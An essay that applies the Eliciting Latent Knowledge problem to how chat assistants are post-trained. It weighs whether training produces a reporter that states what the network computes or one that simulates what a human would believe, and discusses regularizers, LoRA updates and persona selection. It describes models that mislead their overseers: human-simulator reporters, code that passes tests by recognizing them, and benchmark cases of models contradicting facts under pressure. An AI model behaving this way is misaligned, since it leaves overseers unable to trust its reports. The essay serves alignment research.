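# Assistant fine-tuning as a way of eliciting latent knowledge: what happens to the reporter when every weight is trained

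## Predictors, reporters and how a chat assistant is trained

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it has inferred about the world, including things people cannot check for themselves. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but may not report when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and standard example. It was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on making powerful AI systems safe. Most of the report's proposals combine a predictor, which is a model trained to predict observations, with a separate reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor has inferred.

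Chat assistants have no such separate part. Their developers take a base model, a network trained only to predict text, and train all of it further until it answers questions. A base model can contain a fact without outputting it. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a language model what happens if you break a mirror. An early, weak model continues with the remark that the mirror is broken. A stronger model continues with seven years of bad luck, because such texts tend to end that way, though it might well call the belief a superstition if asked about it directly. Does the further training that turns such a base model into an assistant produce a reporter? If so, does that reporter pass on what the network has computed, or what a human judge would believe?

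### The vault and the second head

ARC's example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with more sensors and actuators than a person could operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

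The search therefore optimizes what the camera shows. Some high-scoring plans keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the rater sees a diamond on a pedestal either way. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently clever plan could get round those too. However, if the predictor forecasts a steady picture of a diamond because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens, and then forecasts what the camera will show when the screen rips, its computation must represent the screen somewhere. Asking whether the diamond is still in the room would bring this information out.

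To get an answer, Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two steps, first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. They add a second output head, the reporter, which shares all of the first step but outputs answers instead of video. People then train the reporter on cases they are sure about. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that a person watching can easily see anything it does, including attempts at tampering. Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the plan depends on the reporter generalizing from the easy ones.

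At least two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond in those variables and picks the matching human category. A *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage, which a person would also see, and works out what a person would conclude from them. In ARC's wording, the direct translator reports what the human "should believe" and the human simulator reports what the human "would believe".

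Put the same question to both, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", in three situations:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the robbery fails | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a clumsy thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Later: a thief fakes the camera picture, then takes the diamond | Diamond in place | No | Yes |

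In the two training cases a person can see what happened, so both reporters give the right answer and have the same loss. They differ only in the last case, which cannot appear in the training data because anyone labelling it from the footage would have written "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of worlds with identical footage, one with the diamond and one without. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both because it has only the footage to go on. The training loss doesn't favour either reporter, so we don't know which one gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss) would find.

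That is the favourable case, in which the labellers make no mistakes. If they do make one, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator, whose correct answer is marked wrong.

Many machine-learning researchers still expect training to produce the honest reporter. Christiano's post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that its developers train jointly to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. This is closer to a chat assistant than the vault is. The optimists think that the network already has a model of the world, so a simple translation from that model into language may be the most natural way to score well. Christiano calls this the intended policy. He contrasts it with the instrumental policy, which answers well only because good answers lower the loss; the human simulator is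 one form of it. He worries about joint training in particular because a network that must predict people for its main task already contains machinery for predicting their answers, whereas it may have to build the translation from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think that reuse of this machinery is "almost inevitable" when the predictor and reporter are trained together. The worry seems even more pressing for a language model, because its pre-training consists entirely of predicting what people write.

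### Putting a price on the wrong reporter

If the data cannot tell the two reporters apart, something else in the training has to. ARC's remedy is a regularizer, a penalty that favours one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well. Write $\theta_R$ for the reporter's weights. Training then minimizes

$$L(\theta_R) = L_{QA}(\theta_R) + \lambda\, R(\theta_R),$$

where $L_{QA}$ is the question-answering loss, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength (0.1 in ARC's pseudocode, as a placeholder). To compute $L_{QA}$, a person looks at the footage before and after an action and poses a question that seems to have a clear answer. The reporter answers from the predictor's internal state, and the person scores the answer, with zero for a good one.

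Suppose the human simulator and the direct translator answer the training questions equally well. The first term is then the same for both, and their totals differ by $\lambda\,(R_{\text{sim}} - R_{\text{trans}})$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the translator, provided the penalty is larger for the simulator. But if labellers mark some correct answers wrong, and this adds an average of $\delta$ to the direct translator's loss, its total is lower only when $\lambda\,(R_{\text{sim}} - R_{\text{trans}}) > \delta$. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues set data errors aside and look for the penalty first. A penalty that favours the translator on perfect data will still favour it with some small amount of error, but we can't know how much until someone has such a penalty.

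They consider five candidates for $R$:

- Size: charge the reporter for its complexity, for instance by the sum of its squared weights, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason while a translator needs only to know how each human concept appears inside the predictor.
- Computation time: charge for the work of answering, because the simulator must run through human reasoning to settle even one question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed.
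- Dependence on late-computed variables: charge a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes last, since the predicted footage comes at the very end and the facts behind it come earlier.
- Working with many predictors: charge a reporter that would do equally well attached to a different predictor, because a translator, like a dictionary, fits one language, while a simulator needs only the footage.
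- Inconsistency across inputs: charge for answers that do not hang together, as when two nearly identical scenes both involve tampering and the reporter mentions it only where a person would notice.

Christiano and colleagues also found a counterexample to each of the five, though they thought some were much weaker than others. The formula itself assumes that the reporter's weights are separate from the predictor's, and this assumption is what matters for assistants. $R$ takes the reporter's weights as its argument, and ARC's pseudocode keeps them in their own list.

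### From base model to assistant

The first and longest stage in making an assistant is pre-training. The network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, by minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network. The result is the base model, which continues text rather than answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that a base model also treats commands as text to complete.

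Everything after pre-training goes by the name of post-training, and it normally opens with instruction tuning, which developers also call supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The training data are now pairs of an instruction $q$ and a good response $y$, and the network learns to imitate the response:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

This is the pre-training loss applied to different data, and it is very nearly ARC's baseline strategy. People write or approve answers that they are confident about, training rewards the network for matching them, and the developers hope it will also answer correctly when nobody could have checked the answer. The loss has no term that distinguishes between an answer translated from the network's model of the world and one predicted as what a good annotator would write.

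The next step in the classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In an early success, people preferred the responses of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, to those of much larger base models with carefully written prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular and simpler alternative, drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Both methods train the model to produce what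 people judge to be better. Where raters misjudge, RLHF rewards the misjudgement, which is the labelling-error problem from the vault example with a trained model in place of the labeller.

The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the rater. The model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches or whether code passes its tests. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others in the group, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. This matters for ELK because Christiano and colleagues remark that labels drawn from what actually happened, in cases where a human observer would get it wrong, would favour the direct translator. A program that checks the final number gives no reward for a wrong one, however persuasive the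 working, but it gives full reward to flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Such rewards also exist only for tasks with a checker, and the checker is another sensor that can be fooled. Code can pass the tests by recognizing them, much as the thief fooled the camera. Developers are aware of this problem, and according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent Chinese model, a separate AI agent inspects each coding task for "hackability risks" before the task enters training.

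*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of how training time divides between the base model and post-training. It released the data and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 32 billion weights, base training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training, by SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Pre-training covered trillions of tokens and was followed by a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion more. The team deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The distinction between base model and assistant is therefore less clear than the names suggest, because this base model had seen instructions with their answers before post-training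 began. The team also trained a variant by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning first.

Recipes vary in other ways too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning and "on-policy distillation" as the standard paradigm. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on its predecessor, describes one version of the last step. The developers first train separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to match the experts' output probabilities on text that it generates itself. In that case, the assistant people talk to is trained in the final stage to imitate other models, and human labels influence it indirectly, through those models.

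### Which weights move, and where the answers come out

In all of these stages, training normally adjusts every weight in the network, but many of the changes can be too small to see in the 16-bit precision that developers usually use to store and run models. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and finds that, at this precision, reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT does. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) explains much of the effect. During reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion weights, each update changed more than 99.4 percent of the weights in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps, but well under one percent in the 16-bit copy, because rounding removed most of the changes. These small changes accumulate, and *Sparsity Curse* finds that the share of visibly altered weights grows as training goes on. So the small number of weights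 that visibly change in a single update is not evidence that training has left most of the network alone and built a reporter in one small part of it.

The output side also offers no natural place to separate the reporter from the predictor. In the vault example, one head produces footage and another produces answers, so the second head is easy to identify as the reporter. A language model has a single output head, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before post-training, those probabilities are predictions of text. Afterwards, the assistant's answers come from the same head in the same form. *Sparsity Curse* reports that SFT changes this head significantly, but SFT doesn't add a new one. When an assistant writes "yes", the word is both an answer to the user and a continuation to which the network assigns a high probability. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected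 that as language models grew more capable and less comprehensible, it would become harder to tell whether the models were explaining their own beliefs or making predictions "about what a human would say".

Two common techniques leave the original network intact. One is the adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the base model's weights stay frozen. In the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product approximates the change that full training would have made. According to *Recap* (2025), these thin matrices take up only megabytes.

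A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's internal activations, for example to tell whether a statement the model has just read is true. It has its own weights and plays no part in writing the model's answers, so it is the closest thing in current practice to ARC's second head.

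## Where the reporter is when all the weights are trained

ARC's statement of the problem does not require the reporter to be a separate head. An appendix to the 2021 report, the "Self-contained problem statement", starts from any architecture $M_\theta$, any loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the weights $\theta^*$ that training finds. A solution consists of a modified architecture, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language, and a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training the original network first and then fine-tuning it with a new loss, which is how developers make chat assistants. According to a footnote, the statement applies "almost verbatim" to any system that has acquired useful knowledge through gradient descent.

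The solution succeeds if the new network meets three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the original.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the original's.
3. When somebody does ask, it never gives an answer $A$ that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another answer $A'$.

### Ordinary post-training against the three conditions

Post-training meets the first condition almost automatically because it changes the weights' values but not their number, so each token takes the same amount of computation as before. But an assistant that writes out long reasoning before it answers takes more time in total. The cost of training is also modest, as the example of Olmo 3 showed.

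Whether post-training meets the second condition depends on what we take the original task to be. If the task is predicting text, the instruction-tuning loss does not protect it. That loss counts only the tokens of the response, so the weights can change in ways that make the network worse at predicting novels or web pages. A developer could technically satisfy the condition by keeping a copy of the base model and running it whenever no question comes in. But the weights that answer questions would then be separate from the weights that predict text, and may no longer compute everything the base model does. If the task is instead the work that assistants do for users, such as writing code, developers use post-training to improve it. Tasks are then hard to tell from questions, because a request to fix a program and a question about whether the program works both arrive as text, and the same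 weights handle both.

The main difficulty lies in the third condition, because ARC has no formal definition of "know". Christiano and colleagues offer informal signs instead. The question must be about something real, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and people must roughly understand how that thing affects what they observe. The two answers must differ widely. The network must understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation must reliably track the diamond, and this tracking must be part of why the network achieves a low loss. If a network shows all these signs and still gives the worse answer, that is strong evidence that the proposed solution has failed, though the final decision rests on human judgement.

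The ordinary post-training loss has no term that checks for any of this, but researchers can look for one kind of violation from outside. Ren and colleagues' *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as accurate when its belief matches the truth, and as lying when its response differs from its belief. The tester asks in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, then applies pressure and looks for a contradiction. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used these scenarios in a larger study of eight model families and found models contradicting facts that they state correctly under neutral prompts. So ordinary post-training fails the third condition at least some of the time.

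Passing such a test would not show that a model meets the condition, though, because the test assumes that the model's neutral answer is its belief. A human simulator could give the mistaken answer a human would give in both settings, and the test would count it as honest.

### Four things "the reporter" could mean

A penalty on the reporter has to apply to something in particular. In an assistant there are at least four candidates, and ARC's penalties on size and computation time would measure different things in each:

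| What counts as the reporter | What size would measure | What speed would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tuned network | Everything the network has learned | A full forward pass, plus the length of the answer |
| The update | How much tuning changed the base model | Almost nothing, because changed weights take as long to run as the old ones |
| The part of the forward pass that turns internal state into an answer | The weights in that part | The computation between working out the facts and answering |
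| A choice among speakers the base model can imitate | The bits needed to pick out one speaker | Nothing, because every speaker uses the same forward pass |

The most literal choice of reporter is the whole network, since all of it helps turn a question into an answer. But a penalty on the network's size would apply to what it has learned about chemistry or French as much as to how it reports that knowledge, and the network could reduce the penalty by learning less. A penalty on computation time is no more useful. In a standard network, a forward pass (one run from the input to the probabilities for the next token) takes the same number of operations whether the network is translating or simulating, so the penalty would fall on long answers instead.

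Measuring only the update, $\Delta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, avoids counting the base model's knowledge as part of the reporter. Researchers can measure the update by its length as a vector, by the number of weights that changed, or by its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already has the base model. However, a small update doesn't imply a simple reporter, because it may switch on a large mechanism that the base model already contains, much as one new line in a program can call a very long function. An update also has no running time of its own once a developer has added it to the weights. A LoRA adapter that stays separate adds a little arithmetic, but the amount depends on the adapter's shape and not on what it has learned.

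The answering part of the forward pass comes closest to ARC's picture, in which the predictor first works out what is going on and then extracts its prediction. Christiano and colleagues call this picture a caricature and note that a real model may have no such division. Penalizing this part would require finding the point at which the network has worked out the facts, which may differ between questions. Training also changes the weights on both sides of any dividing line. If a network has 40 layers and the penalty covers only the last 20, training could place the human simulation in the first 20, where it isn't penalized. This can't happen with a separate reporter as long as training it doesn't change the predictor.

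*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the two reporters differ in this kind of internal structure. According to the post, a human simulator reasons for itself, roughly as a person would, instead of reading the predictor's conclusions. It therefore fails on questions that are too hard for people because it lacks the ability to answer them, not because it wants to look good to people. This seems right for a separate head, and the post adds that the predictor need not be trained first. The argument fits an assistant less well, because the same network contains both the ability to answer as a person would and the better information. An assistant might use that information when writing code and still leave it out of its answers.

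The idea of choosing among speakers comes from a different view of what tuning does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a base model as something like an author who can write many characters. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. A simplified way to write this is

$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_s p(s \mid q)\, p(y \mid q, s),$$

where $s$ ranges over possible speakers, $q$ is the question and $y$ the response. If tuning only moves probability onto one speaker, its cost is about $-\log_2 p(s \mid q)$ bits. A speaker to whom the base model gives one chance in 1,024 costs ten bits. The cost may well be low in practice, since developers have made a base model act as a rudimentary assistant with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations and no further training.

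On this view, the direct translator and the human simulator are two speakers, or two ways of portraying the same speaker. A faithful portrayal of a speaker can also leave out much of what the network knows. Marks and colleagues describe models that, after training on archaic bird names, started to say that the United States has 38 states. They suggest that the training made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely. The network presumably still knows the modern number but answers as someone from that period would, so it is acting as a human simulator that simulates a nineteenth-century person. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains, and a tuned network may do things that no choice of speaker accounts for.

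### Predicting video and predicting people

The SmartVault predictor forecasts video. To turn it into a human simulator, training has to add a model of human reasoning, $h$, and apply it to the predicted footage $\hat v$, so that the answer to question $q$ is $h(q, \hat v)$. A base model already contains a large part of $h$ before tuning starts, because its probabilities $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ estimate which answer $a$ would follow the question in a human text.

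In this comparison, text replaces the camera picture. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and fools the guard, who keeps a written log. A good video predictor shows a diamond on the pedestal, and a good text predictor continues the log with a note that the diamond is safe. Both correctly predict what is recorded, even though the diamond is gone, but the text predictor's output, unlike the video, is already the human simulator's answer.

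Instruction tuning therefore starts close to one of the two reporters we want to distinguish. If the base model already gives an approved one-token answer a probability of 0.95, the loss on that answer is only $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, which puts little pressure on the network to change how it arrives at the answer. Training will probably just raise the probability further.

But a base model has to predict many kinds of writers besides the people who label its tuning data, and some of these writers know more than the guard. A newspaper may report the theft the next morning, so keeping track of where the diamond really is helps the model predict the article. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Collin Burns, who has worked on finding truth-like features inside language models, writes that if a model became very good at predicting future news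 articles from their dates, he would expect it to have a superhuman model of the world in an important sense. Training a model to predict people can therefore reward knowledge that the person asking the question lacks, but the model won't necessarily use that knowledge in its answers.

### The price of each reporter in bits

Christiano's 2021 "naive training strategy", the joint training on a task and on questions described earlier, lets us compare what the two reporters require. The hope is that knowledge that helps with the task will also appear in the answers. If an AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should be able to tell us about the merger. If it expects the merger because executives have been holding talks, it should be able to tell us about the talks, but it doesn't have to explain why it decided to buy.

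For the sake of illustration, Christiano supposed that the network's model of the world takes $N$ bits to specify, with $N$ equal to a trillion. The human simulator then needs only 1,000 more, enough to point to the part of that model that represents people's answers. The direct translator needs 10,000 more, because it must specify how the internal model corresponds to natural language. The totals are

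$$N + 1{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad N + 10{,}000.$$

A simplicity prior that halves a solution's probability for every extra bit favors the simulator by $2^{9{,}000}$ to one. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't follow such a prior exactly, but the example shows how training could produce the simulator instead of the translator even though the two reporters share almost all of their machinery.

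After pre-training, the base model already contains the $N$ bits. The gap between the two solutions is still 9,000 bits, but a size penalty can now apply to the additions alone. Measured over the whole network, the solutions differ by about nine parts in a billion, and almost any change in how the network stores facts would hide the difference. Measured as additions to the base model, one is ten times as large as the other. Unfortunately, the smaller one is the human simulator, so a stricter limit on the update would favour the wrong reporter.

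Pre-training may also have already supplied some of the 1,000 or 10,000 bits. Christiano's figures are for a world model that contains people somewhere inside it, so the simulator still has to find their answers. A base model predicts people's answers as its normal output, so the simulator could need far fewer than 1,000 additional bits. The number the translator needs depends on how much of the connection between words and facts the base model has already learned.

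### ARC's argument about shared weights

Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse in an appendix on weight-sharing between the predictor and the human simulator. They want to avoid a reporter that learns quickly by sharing weights with the predictor, because the sharing might favour human imitation. Avoiding it has a drawback, since a reporter that learns from fewer examples can tolerate a higher rate of labelling errors. If 10,000 examples are enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 is safe. Instruction tuning relies on the reuse that ARC wanted to avoid, since it is fast because it builds on what the base model has already learned.

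Yet ARC's main counterexample is a reporter that builds its own model of people, rather than one that reuses the predictor's model through shared weights. Even if we could prevent reuse, building a new model might still be simpler than translating from a predictor that uses very different concepts. We would then need something other than simplicity to rule out the self-built simulator. ARC argues that the two simulators behave alike in most other respects, which makes the self-built one the harder case and the better one to work on. It is also more general, because it can arise even when the predictor contains no model of people.

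The part about simplicity seems sound, but the claim that the two simulators are otherwise alike seems doubtful for language models. ARC hoped that a penalty on computation time would favor the translator, because only the translator could look up its answers. But a language model has often already done the human reasoning in order to predict the text, so the simulator can look up its answer too. A speed penalty that works against a self-built simulator could therefore fail completely against a borrowed one. ARC's argument holds up better for penalties that examine only the answers, such as a check for inconsistencies between similar scenes, because two simulators that give the same answers get the same penalty, wherever they got their model of people.

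ARC also asked whether sharing could make the problem easier. A predictor of the human world has to describe people, and a direct translator contains information about how people use language. This information could perhaps shorten the predictor's description of people and so offset some of the translator's complexity. Christiano and colleagues were sceptical because a human simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully, and may do so in fewer bits.

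### Does the base model already contain the translation?

A more hopeful possibility is that the base model already learned the translation in pre-training, because predicting text well requires connecting words with what they refer to. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined a version of this idea in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. There the honest answerer turns a question into a statement in the model's internal language, finds the answer and turns it back into words. The mimic treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a person would say in reply. The honest answerer is more complex on its own, but Hubinger thinks that taking the world model as given "very plausibly" makes up for all of that extra complexity, because a world model that includes people should contain a lot of information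 about language.

Hubinger also describes two cases in which it would not get them back. In one, the world model represents people at the level of individual neurons, so there is no easy way to read the meanings of words from it. This seems unlikely for a model trained on text, where most of the information about people comes from their words. The other case is more worrying for an assistant. The world model might contain a usable account of how people connect language with facts, but with human mistakes built in. The easiest way to reuse that account would be to copy the mistakes too, and the supposedly honest answerer would then behave just like the mimic. Pre-training text is full of such mistakes. To avoid them, the network must separate what words mean from the errors people make when using them, and it's not clear how much pre-training does this.

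In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano asked whether developers could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer English questions about French grammar and definitions, and then get honest answers about the tone of a French sentence. GPT-3 had learned to predict both English and French, and it must use tone to predict French text, so it has the relevant knowledge. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50 percent, and did not expect systems like GPT-3 to learn the policy of telling people what they want to hear. One commenter on the post judged GPT-3's pre-training "fairly likely to be adequate" for favouring the truth, but was more doubtful about other domains.

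Explaining French is an imperfect test because GPT-3 had already read text close to honest explanations of French, but nothing close to accurate answers that nobody knows. Christiano therefore suggested a cleaner test, in which a program that plays the computer game StarCraft learns to explain the game without having read about it. Burns similarly worries that a future language model might have superhuman beliefs that it never connects to language, much as the game-playing system MuZero learned superhuman concepts of its games without any words for them. Pre-training is thus most likely to have taught a model to put what it knows into words where people already have both the words and the answers, while ELK needs this ability most where people have the words but not the answers.

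Burns is nonetheless fairly optimistic. In a 2022 essay, Burns guessed that language models of the time had a feature corresponding roughly to "what a human would say is true" and no separate feature for what the model itself took to be true. Superhuman models might have both, because a model that has just read several correct answers to very hard questions should predict more correct answers, and representing which answers are correct would help it do so. If there are only a few such truth-like features, choosing among them takes only a few bits. Picking one of four takes two bits, compared with the 10,000 in Christiano's example.

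If this is right, the 9,000-bit gap may almost disappear. That would remove most of the simulator's advantage, but a size penalty would then barely distinguish the two reporters, since both would take few bits to select. Labelling errors could then determine which one training favours. Suppose the direct translator gives a probability of one percent to an answer that an annotator has wrongly approved. Its loss on that example is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, which is more than the two bits needed to choose between four features, while a simulator that predicts the mistake has almost no loss.

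## Penalizing size: how large an update is and what a limit on it would select

ARC proposed its size penalty for a setting in which the predictor is already trained and the reporter is trained from scratch. To produce a human simulator, training has to put all the necessary information about people into the reporter's own weights. The penalty is the squared norm of those weights, $\|\theta_R\|_2^2$.

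Christiano and colleagues use this norm as a stand-in for complexity. A footnote says it is probably not the most realistic choice and that a real version would have to account for the architecture. They also mention weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have moved far. They don't settle on one measure because they expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

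ARC meant the penalty to disfavor the simulator, which has to contain a model of human reasoning. The translator doesn't need to include what people know about how thieves behave, because the predictor has already computed what this thief did.

ARC suggests widening the gap by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as where the diamond is, or even for a single question. The translator then shrinks to a few definitions, but the simulator hardly shrinks, since almost anything a person knows might affect where they think the diamond is.

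### Why the translator can be the larger of the two

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends on how people think, so it stays the same whatever predictor we attach it to. The translator's size depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours, which has no obvious upper bound. Suppose we ask how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator needs a definition of a person in terms of rigid bodies. As the representation moves down to molecules, atoms or fields, that definition gets longer, and eventually it is longer than a complete model of how a human would answer.

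Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. But other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect, and they think the inner workings of existing networks already look complex enough to make translation a large task.

ARC works out a more exact version in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The people in ARC's example see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They have inferred from changes in these counts that their world contains several kinds of object. An object of type D, for example, has size 5 and moves diagonally. They also have catch-all categories, "active" and "stable",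 for patterns they cannot make sense of.

The predictor knows the real rules. It keeps a probability for every possible history of the grid, throws out the histories that contradict the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict the next counts. Now ask how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time:

- The translator converts "D" into a pattern of cells, looks for that pattern in each remaining history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.
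- The simulator takes only the counts from each history, works out what a person would infer from them, and reports that person's probability.

Everything else in the two reporters takes few bits to specify, so which one is smaller depends on the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's list of rules about how objects behave. For a five-cell D, both lists are short. For an object made of a million cells, the translator has to store the whole pattern, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rule people use is still roughly "moves diagonally", and ARC argues that the rules grow more slowly than the patterns. If, for illustration, a pattern takes one bit per cell and the rules take 10,000 bits however large the object is, the translator is the smaller reporter for objects of fewer than 10,000 cells, but it is a hundred times as large as the simulator for the million-cell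 object.

The predictor in this example is very simple to describe because the same short rules apply everywhere, so a simple predictor doesn't guarantee a simple translator. The argument assumes that the patterns have no short descriptions. If a huge object consisted of many copies of one small part, the translator could store the part and a rule for repeating it. But ARC needs only one plausible case in which the penalty fails, and irregular patterns provide it. Whether a real network represents diamonds regularly or irregularly is an empirical question.

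### Measuring the update instead of the reporter

Putting all of an assistant's weights into ARC's formula would charge for everything the network has learned, and a recent theorem makes this fairly exact. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly, with weights stored in steps of a fixed size $\delta$. For a function $f$, let $K(f)$ be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that, as $K(f)$ grows,

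$$\min_{F_\theta = f} \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the minimum is over all networks that compute $f$, and the sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one. The logarithm appears because a weight carries information mainly through its position. Its value can hold only a few bits, but saying which of the many possible weights is non-zero takes more bits as the network grows. If we treat the formula as exact, a function whose shortest program has $2^{20}$ bits, about a million, needs a squared norm of at least $2^{20}/20$, or about 52,000 steps squared.

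This supports ARC's assumption that a small norm goes with a simple function. But the result holds only for the smallest network that computes the function, which training may not find, and it measures the norm from zero. Ordinary transformers also don't loop in this way.

To avoid charging for the base model's knowledge, we can measure from the base weights $\theta_0$ instead:

$$L(\theta) = L_{QA}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2 .$$

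Researchers call this penalty L2-SP. Suppose we believe, before seeing any tuning data, that each weight of a good assistant lies near its value in the base model, and we model this belief as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of that prior is $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. If $L_{QA}$ is the negative log-probability of the training answers, minimizing $L_{QA}$ plus the penalty finds the most probable weights given both the prior and the data, with $\lambda = 1/2\sigma^2$. A large $\lambda$ corresponds to a strong belief that the base model needs little change. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so it also penalizes the knowledge already in the base model.

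Distance depends on both the function and how the network stores it. If a neuron computes $a\cdot\max(0, w\cdot x)$, we can make $w$ a thousand times smaller and $a$ a thousand times larger without changing its output, yet a squared penalty on $w$ alone falls by a factor of a million. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in small networks. Its version of L2-SP does not penalize every weight, and new features that start near zero can move in almost any direction "at little regularization cost". This helps the network learn something new, but it also means that a small penalty is not good evidence of a small change in the network's behavior.

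A second way to keep an update small is to limit its rank. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ changes an $m \times n$ weight matrix using $(m+n)r$ trained numbers, while full training changes all $mn$ (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers at rank 1, compared with almost 17 million with full training. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how large it is in any of them.

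Penalizing an adapter's two thin matrices can rank updates differently from penalizing the change they produce together. For example, one update might have strength 3 in a single direction, and another might have strength 1 in each of four directions. The first has the larger squared distance from the base model (9 versus 4), but the second has the larger minimum sum of squared entries in the thin matrices (8 versus 6).

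Developers can also count the trained parameters or measure the update's description length. Of these measures, description length is closest to what ARC meant by complexity. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a prior based on description length, in which an update $h$ has probability proportional to $2^{-K(h)}$.

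### When a size limit can separate the reporters

All of these measures except the norm measured from zero penalize only what tuning adds to the base model. This removes the main reason to expect a size penalty to work, because a base model already contains much of what made ARC's simulator large.

In the Game of Life example, suppose we pre-train a network on everything the people of that world have written, together with the counts they observed. To predict their writing, it has to learn their rules about D-objects, so the simulator's largest component is there before tuning begins. The translator's list of cell patterns may or may not be there. If the network has learned to connect the word "D" with its own representation of those five cells, the translator also requires only a small update. If it hasn't, tuning has to supply the patterns, and the size penalty counts the whole translator.

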